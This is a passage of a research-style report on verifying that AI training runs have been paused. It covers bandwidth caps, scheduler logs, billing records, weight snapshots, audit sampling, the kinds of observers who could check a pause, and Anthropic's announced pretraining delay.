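Distributed low-communication training, or DiLoCo, trains one model across distant groups of GPUs. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for perhaps 100 to 500 steps. The groups then exchange the total changes in their weights, average them and continue from the same updated weights. Developers have used such methods to train models across slow internet connections, so an operator might use them for reasons other than concealment.

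Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the average traffic by a factor of 500. For DeepSeek-R1, the average would fall from 0.27 terabytes to about 0.54 gigabytes a second. This is still over 370 times the text traffic of a 72-GPU serving group, compared with 190,000 times when updates are exchanged every step.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the method on their two servers, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. The alarm still detected the run easily, because each exchange produced a spike far above the limit. But they used a basic version of the method and made no further attempt to avoid detection.

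A hard cap would have slowed this run much less than it would slow ordinary training. Sending 100 gigabytes at one megabyte a second takes about 28 hours, roughly 20 times as long as the ordinary run took without a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training prohibitively, for example by a factor of 100. By that standard, their limit stops ordinary training but may not stop low-communication training, even of a small model.

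Lucid Computing's minimum of 350 applies to models too large for one pod. The company excludes smaller ones from its estimate, though it says the cap and the router would still prevent efficient training across many pods. A rough calculation casts doubt on this. If each pod held a copy of DeepSeek-R1 and sent one byte per weight, an exchange would take

671 gigabytes / 125 megabytes a second ≈ 5,400 seconds, or 90 minutes.

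At ten seconds a step, 500 steps of training take 83 minutes. If the pods waited for each exchange to finish and could send and receive at the same time, the run would take about twice as long as it would without the cap. Random routing would also be less of an obstacle than in the company's example, because every pod would need the same averaged update.

An operator might still be unable to train a leading model this way. According to the proposal, the largest public runs of this kind had only about 10 billion weights, and infrequent exchanges might work less well for much larger models. But the calculation shows that the cap's strength depends heavily on its exact level. If the verifier allowed only the 6 megabytes a second that a text service needs, each exchange would take 31 hours, and the same run would take more than 20 times as long as without the cap. The operator would also have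 to give up most image services or negotiate a higher limit for them.

Light fine-tuning also reduces traffic. If it changed only 0.1% of DeepSeek-R1's weights, the gradients would shrink to 1.3 gigabytes per step. If copies of the model exchanged gradients every ten seconds, that would still be nearly 200 times the text traffic of a serving group. But the job might fit inside one group and send nothing outside it.

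Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognise, because the machines that generate answers send and receive mostly text. They also need the new weights after each update, and for DeepSeek-R1 those would take up 1.34 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. This transfer goes mainly in one direction and could look like an operator loading a new model. A verifier that exempts model loading from the cap would therefore have to limit how often it happens. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning or light fine-tuning, and they warn that a cap may not work against either.

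## Job-scheduler records and clusters that switch between training and serving

A verifier using power, counters and traffic has to infer what a cluster is doing. The operator's job scheduler already keeps an entry for every job, and if the operator is honest, the verifier can use these entries to answer many of its questions directly.

### What a scheduler records

A scheduler's entry for a job normally contains the job's number and name, its user, its machines, the times of its submission, start and end, and its final state. An exit code shows whether the program ended normally or with an error. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyses six months of entries from 2023. They came from Acme, a data centre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory with 4,704 A100 GPUs across two clusters, one running Slurm and the other Kubernetes. Acme's log also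 lists the processors, GPUs and memory that each job requested, and its working directory. Separate monitoring software recorded GPU activity, network use and power every 15 seconds.

None of the listed fields shows directly whether a job was training. The researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as the job's name, which its user normally chooses. A verifier who did the same would rely on the operator's labels.

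In Kalos, the Kubernetes cluster, a verifier could cover nearly all the GPU time by examining a few large jobs in the log. Pretraining (the long first stage of training a new model) accounted for 94.0% of GPU time but only 3.2% of about 20,000 GPU jobs. That is about 640 jobs, or three to four a day. Tests of models accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time.

### How a pause appears in the log

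One training run usually appears as many jobs, because each restart after a crash or a deliberate stop may create a new entry. Fewer than 5% of Acme's jobs lasted more than a day.

| What happened to the run | Typical state in the records |
|---|---|
| It crashed | Failed |
| The operator froze it in memory | Suspended |
| A more urgent job took its machines | Preempted, or pending again if the scheduler requeued it |
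| Its user stopped it and plans to resume | Cancelled |
| Its user gave it up for good | Cancelled |

A user's pause and a permanent stop therefore look the same in the log. At Acme, cancelled jobs made up about 7% of all jobs but used over 60% of GPU resources. Hu and colleagues report that some users cancelled jobs because they already had the results they wanted, others cancelled to change a run's settings after its training error suddenly rose, and some cancelled jobs had stalled without reporting a fault. Jobs that completed normally used only 20–30% of the resources, so cancellation is an ordinary end to a large training job and reveals little about the developer's plans.

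A verifier has to link separate scheduler entries to find out whether a cancelled run has resumed. The training program's output can help because it usually numbers the steps. If one job ended at step 41,300 and a later one started at step 41,000 in the same directory, the second probably continued the first from a checkpoint. Hu and colleagues used start times, end times and step numbers to reconstruct two of Acme's runs.

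An interrupted job may also resume on different hardware. *Efficiently Executing High-throughput Lightweight LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes a cluster where a preempted task must restart as a new task on another GPU before resuming from its last checkpoint. A verifier therefore needs the records of every machine the operator could use, including those that never ran the original job.

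### Clusters that lend their GPUs

Acme's two clusters served no customers, because the laboratory had a separate cluster for that. When serving is kept separate, an empty log from the training cluster is useful evidence. But other operators were already mixing training and serving. *Harvest* (2026) describes an Alibaba trace from 2020 in which training and inference shared about 6,500 GPUs on 1,800 machines. Lyra, a 2023 scheduler first published as Aryl, lent idle inference servers to training jobs and took them back when customers needed them.

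Newer systems lend GPUs for much shorter periods. They use the spare capacity that exists because operators buy enough serving GPUs for peak demand. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs and found that the GPUs used an average of 18.9% of their computing capacity. *Valve* (2026) reports on a production cluster of 8,054 GPUs that uses spare capacity for inference jobs it can interrupt at any time. This raised utilisation enough to save the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs.

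Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied a week of traffic on 1,100 GPUs that served rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. If the company lent out a GPU whenever its model had received no request for 60 seconds, other work could use about 38% of the GPU time. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the borrower always has work ready and that all copies of a model are idle at the same time.

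Lending on this scale requires fast switching. ModelLess moves an idle model's weights to the server's main memory and releases the GPUs in about a second, and it can have the model running again in about four. Starting a large model from scratch takes over four minutes, a delay that would leave under 8% of the GPU time available to lend. With the 60-second rule, the original service would reclaim each GPU about 99 times a day. Half of the loans would last about a minute or less, although most of the lent time would come from gaps longer than an hour.

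ModelLess can make the ordinary scheduler's log misleading because it schedules models inside programs that keep running. Kubernetes might record one unbroken job on a GPU that has switched between services a hundred times. A verifier would also need ModelLess's own records, which should be detailed because the company bills each service for the time that service holds GPUs.

### Reinforcement learning on serving machines

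Reinforcement learning gives operators a reason to lend serving GPUs to a training run, because much of the run is spent generating answers. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, generation took over 70% of the training time. Their system sends some of this work to GPUs that are also serving customers, possibly in another data centre. It keeps both the served model and the model being trained on each GPU, because reloading a model takes tens of seconds, which is too long for a customer to wait.

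The serving cluster receives new weights after each update but never performs a backward pass or an optimiser update. A detector for either operation would correctly find none, even though the cluster was helping to train a model. A promise to stop training would therefore have to specify whether generating answers for a training run counts as training.

More than 95% of the weights stayed the same from one update to the next, so ROSE sends only those that changed. If the same were true of DeepSeek-R1, each update would shrink from 1.34 terabytes to about 70 gigabytes, plus the data identifying which weights changed. A bandwidth cap would then hinder such a run much less.

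Generation can also use most of the GPUs in a training run on dedicated machines. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating answers for each one that updated the weights. So only about 1,600 to 2,100 of the GPUs were doing what most detectors recognise as training. If all the GPUs were in use throughout, this stage took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. The developers also resized the group that updated the weights without losing the run's progress, so a sudden drop in the number of training GPUs doesn't show that a run has ended.

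Other systems use the same GPUs for training and inference. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a single job in which every GPU alternates between an "infer" state and a "train" state. While the GPUs generate answers, the optimiser state stays in the servers' main memory, so an inspector who examined a GPU's memory then would find much the same contents as on a serving machine.

*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied production runs of this type on 128 and 256 GPUs. It reports that one reinforcement-learning step often takes minutes and can take over an hour, whereas a step in other language-model training typically takes seconds. A five-second window like those in the current-sensor experiments, or even a five-minute window from a power meter, could therefore contain only generation.

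### Why a single inspection is not enough

If generation takes up 70% of each step, an inspector who looks once at a random moment has a 70% chance of seeing only generation. The chance that ten independent looks all miss the weight update is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But ten looks within ten minutes of an hour-long step are far from independent, so the inspector would have to spread them over several steps.

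An operator that trains only part of the time creates a similar problem. If it trains for 10% of the day, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰). This works only if the operator can't react to a check. ModelLess clears a GPU of an inference model in about a second, well before an inspector could reach the server room. Training jobs usually take longer to save and remove, but a few minutes' warning could be enough.

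To confirm a pause, the verifier needs a continuous record of the whole pause. Because it measured continuously, Kimpson's electrical-current sensor detected training that alternated with inference on one GPU. Scheduler logs are also continuous, but the operator writes them and could falsify them.

### Checking the operator's records

An operator that controls the scheduler can edit the log, give a training job a harmless name, or run a program that never appears in the log. A log that shows no training is therefore weak evidence by itself when it comes from an untrusted operator.

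A verifier can at least detect if the operator rewrites the log later. For instance, the operator could send the verifier a hash of the latest entries every hour, which would commit the operator to their contents without revealing them. If the operator later shows the verifier a different version, the hashes won't match. But the verifier can't tell from a hash whether the entries were accurate in the first place.

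The verifier has to compare the entries with evidence from other sources to test whether they are true. If the log shows 5,000 idle GPUs, the site's power use should be correspondingly low. If it shows hundreds of separate chat services, the network shouldn't carry regular exchanges of gradients between them. Customers' invoices should match the services the operator claims to have run. Each additional record makes it harder to keep a false log consistent with all of them, but only records outside the operator's control provide independent confirmation. Acme's 15-second monitoring data would expose an honest mistake in the job log, but a dishonest operator could falsify both.

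### Accounting for a day of GPU time

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 240,000 GPU-hours available each day. The verifier can add up what the operator says it did with them and see what is left over. Here is an invented day at a cluster whose operator has stopped training and now serves customers:

| Use | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving jobs in the log | 192,000 | 80% |
| Batch inference and model tests | 18,000 | 7.5% |
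| GPUs awaiting repair | 9,600 | 4% |
| GPUs with no job | 12,000 | 5% |
| Unexplained | 8,400 | 3.5% |

The unexplained time equals 350 GPUs running all day. This isn't proof of training, because some jobs may have crashed before the scheduler recorded their end, or engineers may have tested machines outside the scheduler. If the other entries are true, the figure is an upper limit on undeclared work.

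How much the unexplained 3.5% matters depends on what the operator promised. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes that large training runs reach about 34% of a GPU's peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day and would need almost a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. With only the unexplained 3.5%, the same run would take about 27 years.

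But a smaller project would fit easily. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 H200 GPU-hours behind a released language model. The unexplained time in the example would provide that many in just over six days. Honest accounts may also have gaps. The paper's list leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental versions, so a developer that kept only this kind of record couldn't account for all the time its cluster had used.

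The next check is whether the serving jobs did as much work as their 192,000 GPU-hours suggest. Suppose customers paid for 360 billion tokens that day and each GPU can produce 2,000 tokens a second at full load. The tokens then account for

360 billion / (2,000 × 3,600) = 50,000 GPU-hours.

That leaves 142,000 GPU-hours, or 59% of the cluster's time, without matching output. An honest service could easily have a gap this large. It would have used 26% of its serving capacity, more than the 18.9% that Gao and colleagues measured, though their figure is for activity inside the GPU rather than output. Shi and colleagues found a more extreme case among Ant Group's rarely used services, where about 3,000 of 4,000 GPUs had no real customer traffic. The company kept their models loaded for later tests or in case it needed to return to an earlier version.

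Token counts also depend on the type of work. A GPU serving only a few users at once produces far fewer tokens an hour than one serving as many as it can, and a count of output tokens leaves out the time spent reading long prompts. Testing models can waste even more time. In one Acme test of a model's programming ability, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time, and checking the programs it wrote took another 19%, with the GPU idle.

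Power readings can narrow the gap. If the GPUs were H100s and stayed loaded but inactive for those 142,000 GPU-hours, they would have used about 17 megawatt-hours at the 122 watts that Vadari measured. At their rated maximum of 700 watts, they would have used 99 megawatt-hours. The difference averages 3.4 megawatts over the day, which a site meter would easily register. Most real services would fall between these extremes, since a GPU with few users still draws much more power than an inactive one. Accounts of this kind can therefore rule out full-speed training on most of a lightly used cluster, but not training on a few hundred GPUs.

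### Billing records and runs split between providers

When a developer rents its GPUs, the cloud provider keeps records of its own. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already record which hardware each customer has and for how long, because they need this information for billing. The customer can hardly alter these records. From them, the provider can estimate the most computation a customer could have performed:

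compute budget = number of GPUs × peak speed × hours of use × expected utilisation.

An invoice doesn't show what the customer did with the computing it paid for. Providers may bill reserved machines by the month, so an invoice might show 1,000 GPUs in use when all of them stood idle. Invoices are most informative when they stop, because a customer that has given up its machines can't be training on them.

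The customer could still be continuing the run with another provider, from a copied checkpoint. Copying it may leave a trace, since providers measure data entering and leaving their clusters. Hu and colleagues count 12 bytes of optimiser records per weight for common training methods, so a full checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would be about 8 terabytes, compared with 1.34 terabytes for the finished model in 16-bit numbers. A transfer of about 8 terabytes just before a declared stop would be worth investigating, although the developer might only be making a backup.

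Developers could also split a run across providers to stay below a legal threshold. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 90 days and moves to a new provider every nine days. Each of the ten providers sees only 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total, because each provider would still see the customer computing at the full speed of a very large run.

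*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns this into a procedure. A provider labels a job as training if its total operations, operations per second and network speed all exceed set thresholds, and as possible training if only one or two do. For each customer, the providers' pooled records then show which of these jobs followed one another and which ran at the same time while exchanging large amounts of data. The procedure adds up the operations of these linked jobs and calls for an inspection if the total or the rate is too high.

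Seferis and Fist argue from assumed capabilities and report no tests on real records. They would set the threshold so low that training a leading model below it would take at least three years. For a model that needs 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which roughly 3,100 H100s could perform. Many large chat services use more than that, so the procedure would flag them as possible training for as long as they ran. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect only a few companies to work at this scale. However, inspectors would learn nothing from a permanent flag on a developer that has stopped training but still serves millions of users.

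The procedure also requires knowing which accounts belong to the same customer, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of their identifying information. Even with correct identities, Seferis and Fist's method fails if the parts of a run exchange almost no data, for example if a developer trains a model's experts separately and combines them at the end. They note that researchers have tried such separate training only on a much smaller scale than the largest runs.

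All of this depends on the provider being independent of the developer. Many leading developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that owns them. Heim and colleagues consider the incentive to collude unusually strong in such cases and recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

### Snapshots of the weights

A verifier that could check whether a model's weights were changing wouldn't have to infer training from power use or job names. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would later check the snapshots against the records.

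On a cluster that only serves, every snapshot should match one of the finished models the operator declared. The verifier can check this using only hashes, so the operator doesn't have to reveal the weights. A training GPU would produce a new hash after every optimiser update. A GPU that generates answers for reinforcement learning would also produce new hashes, because it regularly receives new weights. Snapshots could therefore reveal a kind of training that is hard to tell from inference with most other methods.

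The verifier can check a random sample of GPUs instead of every one. If 100 of 10,000 were secretly training, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. But an honest operator would have to declare every version of its models in advance, because it changes them from time to time and may store the same model in several number formats, each with its own hash.

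The greater obstacle is that both sides have to trust the software that takes the snapshots. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects rival states to reject any complex chip that the other side could have tampered with, and notes that new AI hardware takes years to arrive. Under one example rule in this working draft, which needs no special chip, developers would send an independent body a hash of every checkpoint as they trained. They couldn't then secretly change the record of a declared run, but the hashes wouldn't reveal a run whose checkpoints the developer never reported.

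### Re-running a random sample

Cankaya proposes a system that verifiers could add to existing data centres. Network taps would copy everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep a list of what the machines were doing, and would either keep the original data or be able to reproduce it. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a sealed audit room inside the data centre. Computers there would repeat the calculation and check that they got the same output.

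If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Records checked, all correct | Share of false records that the verifier can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1% |
| 3,000 | More than 0.1% |
| 10,000 | More than 0.03% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the cluster, so checking 3,000 requests gives the same assurance whether the operator served a million that day or ten billion. Repeating a request takes roughly as much computation as answering it the first time, or more if the audit computers have to imitate a different chip. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but hasn't built it.

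Confidentiality is harder to guarantee, because the audit room handles customers' messages and the operator's model weights. Cankaya would put at least three sets of computers there, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would release a result only if all of them got the same one, and it would contain little more than a verdict. A device rigged to give a wrong answer could still leak one bit of information, so the operator and verifier would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Keeping the original data for later checks may also conflict with an operator's promises to delete customers' messages.

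An exact repeat is also difficult because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the workload, so an honest repeat can produce slightly different results and sometimes a different word.

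Cankaya argues that the audit computers can reproduce the original rounding if they know the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among GPUs, and how many requests each GPU handled together. Only the last one changes constantly during serving, and recording it takes a single number. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion weights, using an emulator not yet designed for speed. A verifier could instead accept results that nearly match, but a dishonest operator could then hide some data in the differences.

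Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for an audit room. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but they require much more computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, this would rule out a false-record rate above 0.028% while using only 0.05% of the hardware. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but this extrapolates far beyond the models tested.

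Sampling shows whether recorded work really happened, but it can't directly reveal unrecorded work. A training job that stays inside one group of servers may send almost nothing past the taps, so the verifier still needs to account for the remaining GPU time. Repeated samples can make that accounting more accurate by showing how long each kind of request should occupy a GPU. These measurements could replace the assumed 2,000 tokens a second in the earlier example. Cankaya plans to compare such estimates with the cluster's memory and computing capacity, and to look for hidden jobs with surprise memory tests. The draft gives no results for the comparison, and the memory tests are still at an early stage.

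## What outsiders, cloud providers and inspectors could each confirm

A satellite can photograph almost any data centre, but putting a coil around a GPU's power cable or re-running its work requires the operator's permission. Observers can therefore confirm different things about a stopped run depending on their access. Experts give different answers about which kinds of verification would work now and which would need new equipment, mainly because they assume different amounts of access.

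### Ready now or years away

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to start very soon. In a July 2025 University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

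These conclusions differ less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues wanted methods that would work even in data centres doing secret military work, where a state would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine the machines. One of their schemes would need special verification devices in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them.

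Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to verify that a known data centre isn't doing a large training run. They doubted that power readings and similar signals would be enough against a state, because a state could imitate them, but thought inspectors would do better with temporary access to the code. They were more hopeful about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which they thought would need only minor changes to existing technology.

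*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, and two use separate devices, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress. The paper lists workload classification, which most of the detection experiments attempt, only as a weaker supplement to the six layers.

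How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If n people know and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each person independently had a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with ten people and 87% with 100. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another.

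Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed to verify treaties were the least mature.

| Assessment | Usable now | Still to be developed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Secure processors beside AI chips, a data centre trusted by both sides | Under two years to design and test one such processor; years for most methods |
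| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Network taps, sensors, secure chips, trusted clusters | Depends on research progress |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Nothing sufficient for rules on data-centre computation | Verification devices, a jointly verified data centre | A few years, with serious effort |
| Ansari (2026) | Inspections, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring | Meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of training | Five and a half to eight years before chip meters are widespread |

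### The first error rates

Ansari also found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and argued that regulators would need one before basing decisions on such evidence. Researchers supplied some figures later in 2026. Kimpson, Baker and Graham set their simulated site meter to flag 1% of honest five-minute windows, or 0.1% of honest sites over a whole monitoring period. Kimpson's current sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a real GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which uses power along with other GPU readings, wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows. Verifiers still have no false-positive rate measured at a working data centre.

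The experiments partly confirm Scher and Thiergart's doubts, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected as little as 6% of the training disguised in one way when the evader knew how the classifier worked. Code access may help as much as Scher and Thiergart hoped. Kimpson's check against recordings of the declared work detected nearly all disguised training, but only when the recordings were sound.

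Their favoured bandwidth limit has had a more mixed result. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server test suggests that the limit would stop ordinary training, but perhaps not training methods that transfer less data.

### Four observers

An observer may want to know whether a cluster is running anything, whether it is training, and whether it is continuing the run that the developer said it had stopped. The public can at best answer the first question, by estimating from satellite images or utility figures whether a large site is busy. Harack and colleagues consider such one-sided methods of limited use for checking computation, because a state's detailed computing activity isn't reliably visible to others. Public information can later contradict a developer's claim, for example if the developer releases a model that it could not have trained in the time since the declared pause ended. But a developer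 can avoid this by delaying the release.

A cloud provider knows which machines each customer has rented and when the customer gave them up. It can also measure power and network traffic on its own equipment, which makes the readings harder for a customer to falsify. These records and readings should be enough to recognise ordinary training by an honest customer. If a customer disguises its work, the provider would have to rely on a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, which detected some unfamiliar disguises much better than others. The provider would normally also need the customer's own records to recognise a particular run. Ansari notes that billing data covers only one provider and leaves out any machines the customer owns.

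An inspector with a secure meter at the site boundary can confirm that a cluster is idle even if the operator is hostile, because thousands of busy GPUs can't run on idle power. The meter is much less useful for recognising training, because batteries or slow training steps could hide a run completely. It also can't show which model the cluster is training.

An inspector with access to the machines and records can compare the scheduler's log with the GPUs' power use, re-run samples of the declared work, and check hashes of the weights in memory against those of approved models. If the operator is honest, checkpoints and step numbers should show where a training run stopped and whether it has resumed. A dishonest operator could keep other copies of the checkpoints, so the inspector could confirm only that the run isn't continuing on the machines they examined.

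| Observer | Is anything running? | Is it training? | Is it the stopped run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Roughly, at large sites | No | No |
| Cloud provider | Yes, on machines it rents out | Usually, if the customer is honest; less reliably if not | Only with the customer's records |
| Inspector with a meter at the site boundary | Yes, even if the operator is dishonest | Only if a large run leaves a visible rhythm | No |
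| Inspector with access to machines and records | Yes, even if the operator is dishonest | Probably, though nobody has tested this on a large cluster | Yes, if the operator is honest; otherwise only for the machines examined |

Ansari rates inspections as possible now, but says they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The review also cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the most demanding kind of AI audit not yet technically or organisationally feasible. That audit combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring for deception. So the fourth observer could start work soon, but probably couldn't yet give the strongest assurance against a hostile state.

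### False alarms across 100 sites

An inspectorate would have to watch many sites at once. Suppose it monitors 100 honest sites and starts a fresh test at each one every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The expected number of false alarms is

100 sites × 0.001 = 0.1 a day,

or about one every ten days. Over a six-week pause the inspectorate would receive about four, and the chance of receiving none would be only 0.999⁴²⁰⁰, or 1.5%. An alarm somewhere in the system would therefore be normal even if every operator kept its word.

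The inspectorate could avoid most of these alarms by letting each test run without a restart. The 0.1% limit on the chance of a false alarm in Kimpson and colleagues' test would then cover the entire pause, giving at most 0.1 false alarms on average across the 100 sites. But an uninterrupted test would take longer to detect training that starts late, because a long period without training lowers the running product that triggers the alarm.

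The multipliers in that test average 1 at an honest site, but a few large values pull up the average. The typical effect on the product comes from the average of their logarithms:

average of ln(e) = ln(1/2) + 1/2 ≈ −0.19.

The product therefore shrinks by about 18% per window, and after a day's 288 windows it is around 10⁻²⁴. If an obvious training run then started, with every window producing the maximum multiplier of 35.4, the test would take about 90 minutes instead of ten to raise an alarm. After six weeks without training, it would take more than two days. That delay might be acceptable for a run that lasts months, but a disguised run would produce smaller multipliers and could take far longer to detect. Restarting the test daily limits the delay but causes more false alarms.

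The inspectorate could also wait for a second alarm before sending anyone. If errors are independent, two false alarms on consecutive days at the same site should occur about once in 10,000 days across all 100 sites. Training that the meter can detect would usually set off the alarm again the next day, but so would permitted work that resembles training.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next large training run, in an essay by its chief executive titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment (how reliably they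 behave as intended). No incident prompted the decision.

Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining one model, not to all research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), and its existing models remained available (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Even if Anthropic kept its word, its clusters would still be running and probably doing some training, so an alarm from a detector would not show that it had broken its word. There would also be no checkpoint to look for, because the delayed run had not started.

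An investigator would first need planning documents from before November, since no measurement of a cluster can show when a company intended to start a run. Without those documents, a developer could describe its normal schedule as a delay. The investigator would then need to confirm that no job, or series of linked jobs, was large enough to be the delayed run. Scheduler records should make this manageable if nobody has falsified them and pretraining is concentrated in a small share of the jobs, as it was at Acme.

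The investigator would also have to account for the rest of the computing time. Take an invented developer with 100,000 H100s. At the speed that Heim and colleagues assume for large training runs, these could perform

2.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day × 42 days ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

in six weeks. If 3.5% of the GPU time remained unexplained, at most about 4 × 10²⁴ operations could have gone into a secret start. This would be a useful limit even though it couldn't prove that the developer did no pretraining at all.

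Inspectors could check after the delay. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs, in which auditors would inspect sites and review computing logs afterwards, much as tax authorities examine past accounts. Staff could also provide evidence. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to other work, including alignment. Many of them would probably know whether the run had really been due in November, and some might hear if it had secretly begun.

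The passage announcing the delay includes no specific way to check it, but Anthropic had already let in outsiders who might be able to. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for "embedded evaluators", independent staff who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, and described them as the key step in making slowdown promises verifiable. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive such access.

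Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. These evaluators resemble the inspector with access to machines and records, but the paper also states that no standards exist for what they should be allowed to see or how they should report it.

The public may also see less than the evaluators do. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's six staff can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In its October update, Anthropic gives computing and training information as an example of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish.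 An investigator would need this information to confirm the delay, so readers might have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing the figures behind it.

In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR has no such power. In the November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring all leading AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would check that safety practices "operate as described". Lifland (2026) quotes this phrase in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and supports the proposal.

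Anthropic had recognised the problem months earlier. In June it said that any industry-wide pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had really slowed down, but it gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. In both cases, the public learned of the pause from the company's chief executive.

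### A run that moves elsewhere

A clean inspection covers only the machines that the inspector examined, while a training run can move to any suitable cluster that has its checkpoint. A full checkpoint for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 8 terabytes. Over a 100-gigabit link, copying it would take

8 terabytes / 12.5 gigabytes a second = 640 seconds,

or about 11 minutes. Someone could also carry it out of the building on disks. The original cluster would then pass every test for idleness while the run continued somewhere else.

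A company that moves a training run to other machines will usually have to rent or buy them, which leaves invoices and involves more people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists financial audits as a supplementary method for finding undeclared clusters. An investigator checking a company's claim could start with a list of all the company's computing suppliers and ask each for the same records. This could confirm a true claim and might expose a false one, unless a supplier helped to hide the run.

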